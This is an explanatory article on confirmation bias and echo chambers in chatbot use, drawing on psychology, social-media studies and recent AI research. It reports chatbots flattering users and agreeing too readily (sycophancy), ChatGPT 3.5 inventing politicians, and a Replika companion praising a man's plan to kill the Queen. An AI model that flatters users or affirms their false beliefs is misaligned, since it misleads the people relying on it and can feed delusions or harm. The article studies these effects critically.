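# Confirmation bias and echo chambers in the use of generative AI

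## What are confirmation bias and echo chambers?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear a view repeated and reinforced, and either don't hear outside objections or have already learned to distrust them. Psychologists developed the idea of confirmation bias in the laboratory, and scholars of media and politics gave "echo chamber" its present meaning. Both ideas are older than chatbots, but they now appear regularly in discussions of how chatbots affect their users.

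Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is thinking of opening a bicycle repair shop with a monthly subscription, because people in her town hate surprise bills, and asks for its opinion. The chatbot praises her sharp reading of the market, renames the monthly charge "predictable revenue" and gives four reasons why cyclists would sign up. She ends the conversation more confident in her plan. She has a better description of it, and perhaps a reason or two that she hadn't thought of. But she may have learned nothing about the cyclists in her town, because the chatbot might also have praised a shop that charged by the repair if she had proposed that instead.

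### The 2-4-6 task

Her question to the chatbot tested an idea, and psychologists have spent more than sixty years studying how people do this. In the classic experiment, the English psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind (Wason, 1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*). The students had to discover the rule by writing down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice. Wason told them after every set whether it fitted, and asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

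A student in Wason's experiment might look at 2-4-6 and suppose that the rule is "even numbers rising by two". He tries 8-10-12, the first set tried in three of the six records that Wason printed, and is told that it fits. He then tries 14-16-18 and 20-22-24, and both fit. Now sure of his rule, he announces it and learns that it is wrong. The true rule was "rising numbers". Every set of even numbers rising by two also fits that rule, so no test of this kind could have shown him his mistake. He needed to try a set that broke his own rule, such as 2-4-7. Learning that it fit would have disproved "even numbers rising by two".

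Wason pointed out that a set can eliminate the student's hypothesis only if it conflicts with the hypothesis and still gets a yes. The set 6-4-2 conflicts with it but gets a no, as the hypothesis predicted, so the student can't rule the hypothesis out.

Six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 first announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. The 22 had also stopped early, after fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the students who got it right.

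Some students who were told their rule was wrong proposed the same rule again in different words. One had proposed a starting number, then its double, then its triple. Told that this was incorrect, the student tried more sets of the same kind and then proposed that the second number is double the first and two-thirds of the third, which is the same rule. Wason concluded that changing the description of a rule made people think they had changed the rule. When a chatbot restates someone's idea in better prose, that person can make the same mistake and think the idea itself has changed.

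The task has its critics. Wason himself acknowledged that students used to number puzzles with one right answer may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2-4-6, and that "rising numbers" may have seemed too trivial to consider. He replied that their failure mattered less than their strategy, which tended to keep them from finding the right answer. In 1962 the psychologist N. E. Wetherick raised a stronger objection, that the numbers alone do not show what a student was trying to do. Someone who writes 3-5-7 may be looking for support for "rising by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". The experiment, which researchers have since adapted for chatbots, therefore shows how people test a guess more clearly than it shows why they test it that way.

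### When looking for a yes makes sense

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha addressed that gap between method and motive. They gave the students' method a more neutral name, the positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a "yes". They argued that people use this strategy as a general habit, and that it is often a good one. Whether it misleads depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

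They illustrated this with a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising works, the belief is too narrow. A firm that runs only commercials will see them all succeed and never find out that magazine advertisements would have worked too. If only prime-time commercials work, the belief is too broad, and running commercials at different times will expose the error because the daytime ones will fail. Trying radio would not expose it, since radio would fail whether all commercials work or only prime-time ones do. Wason designed his task so that the obvious guesses were too narrow.

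Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to catch a mistake. Let T be the cases that really have some property and H the cases that the hypothesis picks out. A positive test exposes an error with probability P(not T | H), the share of picked cases that turn out to lack the property. A negative test, on a case that the hypothesis leaves out, exposes one with probability P(T | not H). If the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there really are, so that P(H) = P(T), then

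P(not T | H) = P(T | not H) × (1 − P(T)) / P(T).

For any property that fewer than half of all cases have, the fraction at the end is greater than one, and the positive test is more likely to find a mistake. For example, if 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis also picks out 100 people, 40 of them correctly, then it has wrongly included 60 people and wrongly left out 60. The chance of finding a mistake by examining someone it picked out is 60 in 100. The chance by examining someone it left out is 60 in 9,900, or about 0.6%, because the same number of errors is spread across a much larger group.

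This corrects the usual moral of the 2-4-6 task, that people should always look for cases outside their hypothesis. Klayman and Ha thought that most everyday hypotheses concern uncommon things, and that people seldom take seriously a hypothesis that covers far too many or too few cases. Where both conditions hold, testing cases that fit a hypothesis is a sound way to find out if it is wrong. In Wason's task the second condition fails. Rising numbers make up only about a sixth of all possible sets, but "even numbers rising by two" covers a tiny part of that sixth, so no set that fits the hypothesis can show it to be wrong.

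The owner of the planned bicycle shop could therefore run a good positive test by asking twenty local cyclists to put down a deposit. Her hypothesis predicts that many will agree, but they are free to refuse.

### Searching, interpreting, remembering

Confirmation bias covers more than the choice of tests. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) reviewed the psychological research and stressed that the term refers mainly to unwitting behaviour. A defence lawyer knowingly presents only the evidence that helps the client, whereas a person with confirmation bias builds the same kind of one-sided case while believing they have weighed the evidence fairly. People do this to protect beliefs they care about, but Nickerson found good evidence that they also do it with questions they have no stake in, as Wason's students did.

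The bias can enter at three points. In a biased search, people look only for information that would support their view. The shop owner does this if she asks only why the subscription would succeed. Nickerson cites work by David Perkins and colleagues in which people readily produced reasons for their own side of a controversial issue but few for the other. They were able to give reasons for the other side when explicitly asked.

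People can interpret information in a biased way even when none of it is missing. Two people who disagree can read the same page and each find support for their view. Deanna Kuhn, whose work Nickerson also describes, gave children and young adults evidence that contradicted a theory they favoured. They often ignored the conflict or attended to the evidence selectively, and they interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they liked the theory it was presented with. Jonathan Baron found that many people also rate one-sided arguments above arguments that deal with both sides. Such a reader will take a chatbot's unqualified praise for a stronger case than a careful reply that includes reservations.

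Confirmation bias also affects memory. When Kuhn's participants later recalled their theories and the evidence, they tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered the theory. A user may read a warning about winter cancellations, understand it, and a month later remember only the four reasons in favour.

### Bubbles and chambers

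Confirmation bias can occur entirely within one person's thinking, whereas terms such as "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" concern the supply of information around a person. Writers use these terms loosely, often as synonyms. The simplest is selective exposure, which means choosing sources or information that agree with one's existing views, as when a reader buys only her own party's newspaper.

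The internet activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. A filter bubble forms when a search engine or social media feed records what a person has clicked on and shows more of the same, usually without the person knowing what it has left out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had been writing about the internet and extremism since 2001, used "echo chamber" for enclosed settings from which dissenting voices have dropped out. He argued that like-minded people who talk mostly to one another there tend to adopt more extreme versions of the views they already held.

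The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this usage conflates two quite different conditions. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2018) reserves the term "epistemic bubble" for a setting in which other views are merely missing, which can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines someone whose online friends are all intelligent professors of aesthetics. This person will hear everything about new opera in New York but could entirely miss the country's slide into fascism, even though each friend is a reliable source.

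An echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, depends on whom its members trust. They hear about outside views, often a great deal, but they have already learned to see the people who hold them as dishonest, malicious or incompetent. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the "mainstream media" gave his listeners a reason to dismiss whatever it reported. Sharing this distrust is part of belonging to the group, so members see each hostile report from outside as more proof that the insiders were right.

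A bubble is easy to break, because a person inside it has little reason to reject a missing fact once it turns up. The same fact may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members already expected their enemies to say it. Nguyen therefore classes most of what Sunstein and Pariser described as bubbles. The definition of an echo chamber at the start of this section is a little wider than Nguyen's, since it includes settings that keep objections out as well as those that discredit them. Like Nguyen's, it excludes settings where other views happen to be absent.

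Even an epistemic bubble, the milder condition, can inflate confidence. Nguyen's example is a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses trusted advisers because they also believe in it, and then becomes more confident because they all agree, even though choosing them that way guaranteed their agreement.

### The dispute over social media

Researchers have long disagreed about how many people live in such settings. Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* and concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than commonly assumed. They found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies and found no consensus on whether echo chambers exist or what effects they have.

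Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their methods. According to Hartmann and colleagues, studies that map who is connected to whom tend to find echo chambers, while studies of the content people see find less support for them. This is unsurprising, since people befriend others like themselves, so a map of friendships will show clusters almost anywhere, whatever the people in them read.

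The largest body of data on what people see comes from Facebook. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American adult user in 2020 got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one in five users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Most of this content was not about politics. For three months around the presidential election, the researchers reduced like-minded content by about a third for some of a group of 23,377 consenting users. None of eight measures of political attitude changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

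*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023 moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching in the other direction had little effect (Nature Asia, 2026), and users on the algorithmic feed had become more likely to follow conservative activists. An experiment that only removes an influence can therefore miss the effect of introducing it. Still, the term "echo chamber" fits a feed that returns each user's own opinions, not one that moves opinion in one political direction. Counts of like-minded posts, however complete, also don't measure the distrust of outsiders that Nguyen's definition requires.

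### What a chatbot is

A social media feed selects from things that other people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies. It does this with a language model, a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text, one small piece at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any text plausibly. They then train it further, partly on human ratings. People compare different replies to the same request, and the training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, these ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. The model produces each answer by continuing the conversation so far, so the text it works from includes the shop owner's enthusiasm for subscriptions.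 That text usually also includes a system prompt, which comes before her first message and contains standing instructions from the company that offers the chatbot. The system prompt may ask for a warm tone or for blunt criticism, and she normally won't see it.

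## Can one person and a chatbot form an echo chamber?

Some researchers already say that one person and a chatbot can form an echo chamber. In *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots messages that expressed an opinion and labelled each reply as agreeing or disagreeing. All five tended to agree, some more strongly than others.

A chatbot that agreed with an opinion from one user and with its opposite from another would clearly be echoing its users. A tendency to agree isn't enough to show this, because a chatbot that gave every user the same verdict would also agree with most opinions if most of them were popular or well supported.

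The chatbots in that test are now old, but newer ones still agree too readily in some situations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that sycophancy depended heavily on what the user wanted endorsed. Responses to users who showed an inflated opinion of themselves averaged 3.27 for sycophancy, compared with 1.72 for responses to unethical proposals.

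A chatbot that agreed with everyone would not be an echo chamber for that reason alone, just as one flattering friend is not. In *There is no fresh air*, Brian Carey and Elizabeth Ventham (2025) reviewed the definitions that philosophers and others have proposed and found four recurring parts: an enclosed setting, a core belief that its members share, a process that amplifies this belief, and a manipulation of trust that gives insiders too much credit and outsiders too little. Nehring and colleagues measured something close to amplification but did not measure the other three parts.

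Carey and Ventham also make two points that support the idea that a person and a chatbot can form an echo chamber. Members of an echo chamber need not all talk to one another, since a video blogger and an audience can form one. The undue credit can also come from an algorithm, without anyone intending it, so a chatbot's lack of motives doesn't disqualify it. But their main conclusion is that these definitions fit almost every group a person could belong to, and that people need many such groups to get through life. If they are right, calling a chatbot an echo chamber is not very informative unless one specifies what happens in the conversation.

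### Text made to order

Social media echo chambers depend on selecting posts that agree with their members, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply to each prompt. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) describes this as a different route to the same danger, in which the model "reflects and elaborates" what the user already thinks. Newspaper readers can find an article that agrees with them only if somebody has written it. If a woman is planning a bicycle repair shop with a monthly subscription, a chatbot can write a case for it that mentions her town and that nobody has made before.

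Some selection remains, because every reply leaves out most of what it could have included, and small cues from the user affect what goes in. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, illustrate this with the question of what color a football is. The American spelling suggests a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a black and white one. They treat the echo chamber as another case of the same process, in which a model infers from the wording whether a user believes a piece of misinformation and adjusts its answer. Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it factual questions about public figures, and the answers differed with the affiliation.

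Chatbots can also narrow what people see even without any information about them. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment with a catalogue of live events on a platform that kept no user profiles. People who searched by chat explored less of the catalogue, and more often asked for things it didn't contain. They started from what they already had in mind, and the chat showed them more of that.

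### Repetition over a conversation

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) reserves the term "echo chamber effect" for agreement that builds up over several exchanges. In its example, a user says that immigrants are taking jobs from locals, and the model answers that many people believe immigration can affect the availability of jobs. The user is delighted, and the model then says that people often suggest reducing immigration to protect local employment. Both replies are literally true, but the conversation has moved in two steps from a doubtful factual claim to a policy based on it.

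In *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, a perspective piece without data, Du (2025) expects this to get worse as a conversation goes on, because each reply becomes part of the text that the next one must fit. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) has since reported that the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. Chatbots can therefore reproduce the repetition found in an echo chamber, and because they use new words each time, a user may mistake a restatement for further support.

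### Objections within reach

The comparison is weaker for objections. Carey and Ventham worry that people in an echo chamber hear opposing arguments only from insiders who reject them and present them badly. A chatbot user can ask for the strongest case against her plan and get it within seconds, written as a convinced opponent might write it.

A chatbot user has to ask for the other side of an argument. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed over 2,000 people in 70 countries about their use of AI, and 77 per cent wished that it were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. They could all have asked for the other side, so either they seldom do or the answers don't satisfy them.

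One reason users don't ask a chatbot for objections is that its reply looks complete. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that finished answers with no visible uncertainty or conflict make readers passive. When search results disagree, readers can at least see the disagreement. A conversation with a chatbot is also private, so nobody who knows better can overhear and object, as someone might at a family dinner or in an online group. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) adds that reinforcement is harder to detect inside individual conversations than across a social network.

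### The "chat-chamber" study

An experiment in India and Ireland shows that some users rarely look beyond a chatbot's reply. For *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 114 people to find out which LGBTQIA+ politicians (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and others) had won office in their country, and when. Fifty-nine used ChatGPT 3.5 and 55 used Google Search. Participants worded their own requests and had up to two hours. The Google users did far better on every question.

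| Office | Correct with ChatGPT 3.5 | Correct with Google |
|---|---|---|
| India: state legislative assemblies | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| India: national parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| India: village councils | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Ireland: county councils | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 |
| Ireland: national parliament | 1 of 34 | 18 of 30 |
| Ireland: European Parliament | 1 of 34 | 9 of 30 |
| Ireland: prime minister or deputy | 8 of 34 | 18 of 30 |

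ChatGPT 3.5 made up some politicians, described activists as elected members, and labelled several heterosexual politicians as gay. In interviews over the following week, some participants explained why they had found such answers believable. One had read that India's parliament had four LGBTQIA+ members, when it had none. He said this "felt normal" given the growing acceptance in his area. Another accepted a false statement that a politician was gay, and pointed to the man's long hair and troubled marriage as evidence.

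Jacob and colleagues interviewed 11 ChatGPT users and 12 Google users. Two of the ChatGPT users had checked their answers, compared with ten of the Google users. The ChatGPT users found the chatbot quick and its answers detailed, and one was reassured because it gave only one answer. The researchers use the term "chat-chamber" effect for cases where a chatbot supplies false information that fits the user's attitudes and the user doesn't check it.

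The evidence that people failed to check is good, but the comparison with Google makes it look slightly better than it should. Google users have to open several pages to get an answer, so some of their apparent checking was probably just looking for one.

The evidence that the false answers suited people's attitudes is weaker. Of the 60 wrong answers in India, 31 said that voters had never elected such a politician to the office in question, which hardly fits a belief in growing acceptance. Many of the Irish failures weren't false, since ChatGPT 3.5 often named nobody and recommended official websites and advocacy groups. The researchers also didn't collect the participants' prompts or compare people with opposed views. They describe their participants as broadly sympathetic to LGBTQIA+ people. A hostile user might have received the same false answers, in which case ChatGPT 3.5 was making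 things up without echoing anybody. Jacob and colleagues expect other models to have the same effect, because they attribute it more to people's trust in chatbots than to the errors of one model, but they leave this for others to test.

### Trust without a campaign against outsiders

The Irish answers fit the echo chamber comparison poorly in another way. Rush Limbaugh taught his listeners to distrust the mainstream media, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 referred its users to the authorities, although they didn't follow that advice.

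According to Nguyen, an echo chamber both inflates trust in insiders and discredits outsiders. The chat-chamber interviews contain plenty of inflated trust. One interviewee knew that ChatGPT had given false information about politicians but still trusted it because it had helped with cooking and with advice on mental health. The interviews contain less distrust of outsiders, and that distrust did not come from the chatbot. One participant, who had almost stopped using Google, complained about its junk results and said that teachers didn't know some of the answers either.

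This difference matters when someone encounters a contrary fact. One ChatGPT user doubted what the chatbot had written about a politician from his own state, looked the man up on Google, and corrected the answer. Unlike a loyal member of Limbaugh's audience, he had no ready-made reason to disbelieve what he found.

### The missing group

People in an echo chamber also seem to have many others who agree with them. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein about a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes surer of the headline with each copy. Similarly, the followers of an imaginary Guru Jane, who repeat whatever she says, add no support to her claims, however many of them there are. A chatbot, by contrast, has only one voice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) objects to this, arguing that a single persona creates an illusion of authority. An authority can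 also mislead people, but not in the same way as an apparent crowd.

Still, a chatbot can give the impression that many people share a view. In the exchange about immigration, "Many people believe" refers to supporters whom the user can't identify or count. Someone who asks three chatbots the same question may also take their agreement as independent support, though chatbots tend to give similar answers to everyone. People may even reinforce one another's beliefs through a model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes that models learn beliefs from what people write, reinforce those beliefs in their users, and then learn them again from what the users go on to write. These people never meet, and the hypothesis concerns whole populations over years, so it does little to explain what happens to one person in an evening.

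An echo chamber may not need a group. In earlier work Nguyen described "personal" echo chambers, which a well-meaning individual can build alone in a subject such as morals or art, where no test can show whether a supposed expert is one. Many people consult chatbots on such matters, for example whether a poem is good or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which one agreeable chatbot is enough to make a user nearly certain of a false belief.

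### Osler on hallucinating with AI

The philosopher Lucy Osler has given the fullest account of what one person and a chatbot can do together. People commonly say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces a falsehood. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), Osler argues that people can also hallucinate with a chatbot. She uses the word loosely, and most of her examples are false beliefs.

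Osler's argument starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking and remembering can extend beyond the brain into tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in his notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory. If a chatbot replaced the notebook and added a museum that doesn't exist, then on this view Otto's own remembering would have gone wrong. Osler is more interested in errors that come from the user, which the chatbot then affirms and develops, than in errors like this one that come from the chatbot.

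Her main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a figure from the *Star Wars* films. He had discussed this for weeks with "Sarai", a companion chatbot made by Replika, which replied that it was impressed, that his plan was wise and that he was well trained.

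Osler thinks Chail used Sarai in two ways. He stored and worked out his plans with it, as he might once have done in a journal. He also treated it as someone who knew him, and its approval made a private fantasy feel shared. People ordinarily rely on others to check what is real. Osler, who has tinnitus, asks her partner whether the ringing is audible to them too. A chatbot seems to offer the same check, but it can't observe the user's surroundings and must build on what the user tells it. In an example Osler imagines, she asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts that the vault exists and suggests a lawyer.

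A cult can also sustain a delusion, and in Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) Osler explained how she thinks a chatbot differs. Finding people who share a delusion usually takes effort or bad luck, while a chatbot is always available. Other people, even deluded ones, also have their own contact with the world and their own perspective on it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot always centres on the user. In this respect it is more closed than an echo chamber, where a member may at any time notice something the others have missed. Longreads recommended the interview in *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), using the phrase "intimate echo chambers".

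Osler's argument is conceptual, and Chail's case is hard to generalise from. Psychiatrists judged that he had psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations. Nobody can say what he would have done without Sarai, and Osler presents it as speculation that the chatbot's approval helped turn his belief into action. But her point about the limits of a chatbot's information doesn't depend on this case, or on accepting that minds extend into notebooks. A chatbot can look up the capital of France, but it usually can't check whether a user's account of her mother is fair.

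### A mirror or a bubble?

If a chatbot builds on whatever the user tells it, "mirror" may be a better term than "echo chamber", because the answer changes with the person asking and the word doesn't suggest a crowd or a campaign against outsiders. But unlike a mirror, a chatbot adds content of its own. The shop owner got reasons as well as praise, and Sarai gave opinions on Chail's plan. A chatbot can also disagree with the user. Nehring and colleagues found only a tendency to agree, which was stronger in some chatbots than in others.

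"Epistemic bubble" describes most conversations with a chatbot better than "echo chamber" does. The shop owner has no reason to distrust people who dislike subscriptions; she just hasn't heard from them. But Nguyen was describing networks of friends or other sources with gaps in what they cover, whereas a language model has learned from writing on every side of most questions. The opposing view is missing only from the conversation, so it is easy to ask for. It is also easy to overlook, because a user who knows how much text went into the model may assume that any serious objection would have come up. The term is milder, but that doesn't mean bubbles are safe; *Epistemic bubbles and contextual discordance* argues that they are harder to burst than Nguyen supposed.

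### When the term fits

The term "echo chamber" fits when the conversation also begins to shut out objections. The user has to keep returning to the same view, and the replies have to keep supporting it because she holds it. She must also have a reason to dismiss people who disagree, and the chatbot's replies must strengthen that reason, even if it came from elsewhere. Osler imagines a person convinced that an election was stolen, who works out with a chatbot how the fraud happened and who was responsible. Once she believes the officials are culprits, their denials no longer count against the theory. In Chail's case, Sarai reassured him that he wasn't mad, which gave him a ready answer to anyone who might have told him that he was.

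One flattering conversation is far from enough to put the owner of the planned bicycle shop in an echo chamber. She would be much closer to one if she came back every evening for a month, mentioned that a friend who runs a repair shop expects the subscription to fail, and got the reply from the chatbot that established owners often feel threatened by new business models. She could then take every warning from her friend as a sign of envy.

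## How do people's beliefs get into the questions they ask?

A chatbot can echo a user's view only if that view is in the conversation. The owner of the planned bicycle shop stated hers openly when she described her plan and gave a reason for it. Users also convey their views less openly through framing, the assumptions, direction and wording they build into a request. If the shop owner had typed only "Why do customers like subscription repair plans?", she would have stated no opinion, but her question would have assumed that customers like them.

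A directional query is one worded towards a particular answer. The usual example in this research is "health benefits of caffeine", and its opposite is "health risks of caffeine". Someone who wonders whether coffee is good for them could type either of these, or the neutral "health effects of caffeine".

### Why a relevant answer is a narrow one

Google built its search engine to favour pages that are relevant to the query and that other sites link to. A page about the benefits of caffeine matches a query about benefits better than a page about risks, so it ranks higher. In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, the marketing researcher Oleg Urminsky recalled that searches for benefits and searches for risks sometimes led to different pages of the same website. A search for "health effects" brought up a mixture of the two. Balanced information was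 available, but people who searched for benefits mostly didn't see it.

A tool that answers only the question asked is working correctly. Someone who asks for the height of the Eiffel Tower wants only a number. Stafford adds, in *Confirmation bias in search*, that a person looking for ways something is great should get different results from a person looking for ways it is terrible. This becomes a problem when people want to know about a whole subject but ask about only one side of it.

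Stafford, a cognitive scientist, asked Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city and read that it was the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. He then asked whether it was a safe city and read that it was among the safest major cities in the UK. But people who repeated the test after he posted it online did not see this difference, and he wondered whether he had stopped at the first example that suited him.

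*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that the way people word their prompts to language models may selectively expose them to views they already hold, possibly without their being aware of it. A reader who buys only her own party's newspaper makes a similar selection, but she knows that she is choosing a side.

### Do search terms follow beliefs?

Leung and Urminsky (2025) did the most thorough work on this question in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, which reported 21 studies with 9,906 people in all. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine and future gas prices, and then what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search term.

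On all six topics, the terms leaned towards what people already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 among another 713 people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. According to Scientific American, what participants typed about caffeine included "caffeine negative effects" and "benefits of caffeine".

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.13 means that people's beliefs account for less than 2% of the variation in the direction of their search terms, and a correlation of 0.34 means about 12%. Most people chose a neutral term. The share of terms that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. So only a minority of people ask slanted questions, and their slant tends to match their beliefs.

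Ordinary searches look much the same. Leung and Urminsky collected the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, and coders judged 26% of them directional. They also found that between the 2020 presidential election and the inauguration, people in American states that voted more Republican searched more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53). However, this compares states rather than individuals, and some people may have typed "Trump won" to check a claim they doubted.

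### What opposite questions do to beliefs

People who search for benefits may end up with more positive beliefs only because they already held them before searching. To rule this out, Leung and Urminsky randomly gave each person one of two opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", had them search Google for it, and then asked what they believed.

On all six topics, people ended up leaning in the direction of the term they had received. The table gives the difference between groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

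| Topic | Search terms that leaned either way | Correlation with prior belief | Effect of opposite terms on Google | Effect of opposite terms with ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | see below |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
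| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

The wording of the search term might itself have influenced people by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted. To check this, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people identical Google results under different search terms about caffeine. Participants' beliefs didn't differ by search term, so the difference in the main experiment came from the search results.

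The researchers also tested topics that people had chosen for themselves. Each of 674 people named a food or drink and typed in a query, and a custom search engine secretly replaced it with a search for either the benefits or the risks. Those who saw benefits rated the item 4.30 for healthiness on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw risks. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35, which is modest.

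In the experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, each of 774 participants read the chatbot's reply to one of two opposite queries on caffeine, gas prices, crime rates or nuclear energy. The replies also mentioned the other side; the one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Beliefs still moved in the direction of the query on all four topics. According to Urminsky, this happened because the replies covered what the user had asked in several detailed paragraphs and added the other side as a caveat, and people respond to the overall weight of what they read.

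For caffeine, the paper reports an effect of 0.1 as highly significant (p < 0.001). The 0.1 is probably a misprint, because with about 190 people per topic, an effect would have to be near 0.5 to reach that level of significance. The other three effects are all close to 0.5, which suggests that a chatbot's brief acknowledgement of the other side offers little protection.

In these experiments the researchers supplied the slant, but they also tested the whole sequence with 751 people, who rated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote a search term, searched Google and rated their beliefs again. Half searched with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, a rating one point higher before the search was associated with a rating 0.64 points higher afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term.

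Narrow searching helped old beliefs survive, but only slightly. The direction of the search term accounted for about 0.045 of that 0.64. People mostly kept their beliefs whichever way they searched, perhaps because one search about caffeine isn't a good reason to change their minds about it. The effects in the table are larger because everyone in those experiments used a slanted term, which most people don't do on their own.

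A slanted search can also change what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then offered them a caffeinated or decaffeinated energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had looked up risks.

### Slanted questions from people who want to know

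Motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to reach, seems to explain only a small share of the slanted questions people ask. Leung and Urminsky asked participants in four of their studies why they had chosen their search terms. In the two where people picked their own food or drink, only 8% and 11% said that they wanted to confirm what they believed, and the shares in the other two were lower. Leaving these people out hardly changed the results. For instance, the correlation between beliefs and search terms fell from 0.34 to 0.31.

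People don't always know their own motives or admit to them, so the true figures may be higher. But the positive test strategy would produce the same queries without a hidden motive. Someone who suspects that caffeine is healthy looks for its benefits, just as Wason's students tried more even numbers.

This is a poor way to test such a belief. When the shop owner asks twenty cyclists for a deposit, they can refuse. But someone who searches for the benefits of caffeine will get the "yes" that her hypothesis predicted even if caffeine does more harm than good, because almost anything people eat or drink has some benefits that somebody has written about.

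Leung and Urminsky chose topics they expected people to want information about. Urminsky said in the interview that the answers about motives would be quite different for hot-button political issues. According to the paper, the effect should shrink or vanish if people all use the same obvious search term whatever they believe, if the tool gives a balanced answer to any wording, or if people hold their views too firmly to change them.

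The truth of the claim probably matters as well. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports an earlier experiment on misinformation in which some participants were told to search for support for what they were inclined to believe. Searching reduced belief in the false claim on average, whatever people's goals were, and reduced it most among those who were inclined to believe the claim and were told to confirm it. They may have run into corrections, which are hard to avoid when searching for a well-known falsehood. But searching also worsened participants' feelings towards South Korea and ethnic Koreans living in Japan.

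### Do people ask a chatbot more slanted questions?

People tend to type a few keywords into a search box but write whole sentences to a chatbot, which leaves more room for opinion. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) provided early evidence that people do include their opinions in what they ask chatbots. They asked 115 Americans to research one of three disputed policies: universal health care, student debt forgiveness, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.

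The researchers built their own web search, which returned a list of articles, and their own GPT-4 chatbot, which came in versions with and without references. All of them drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, with about as many in favour as against.

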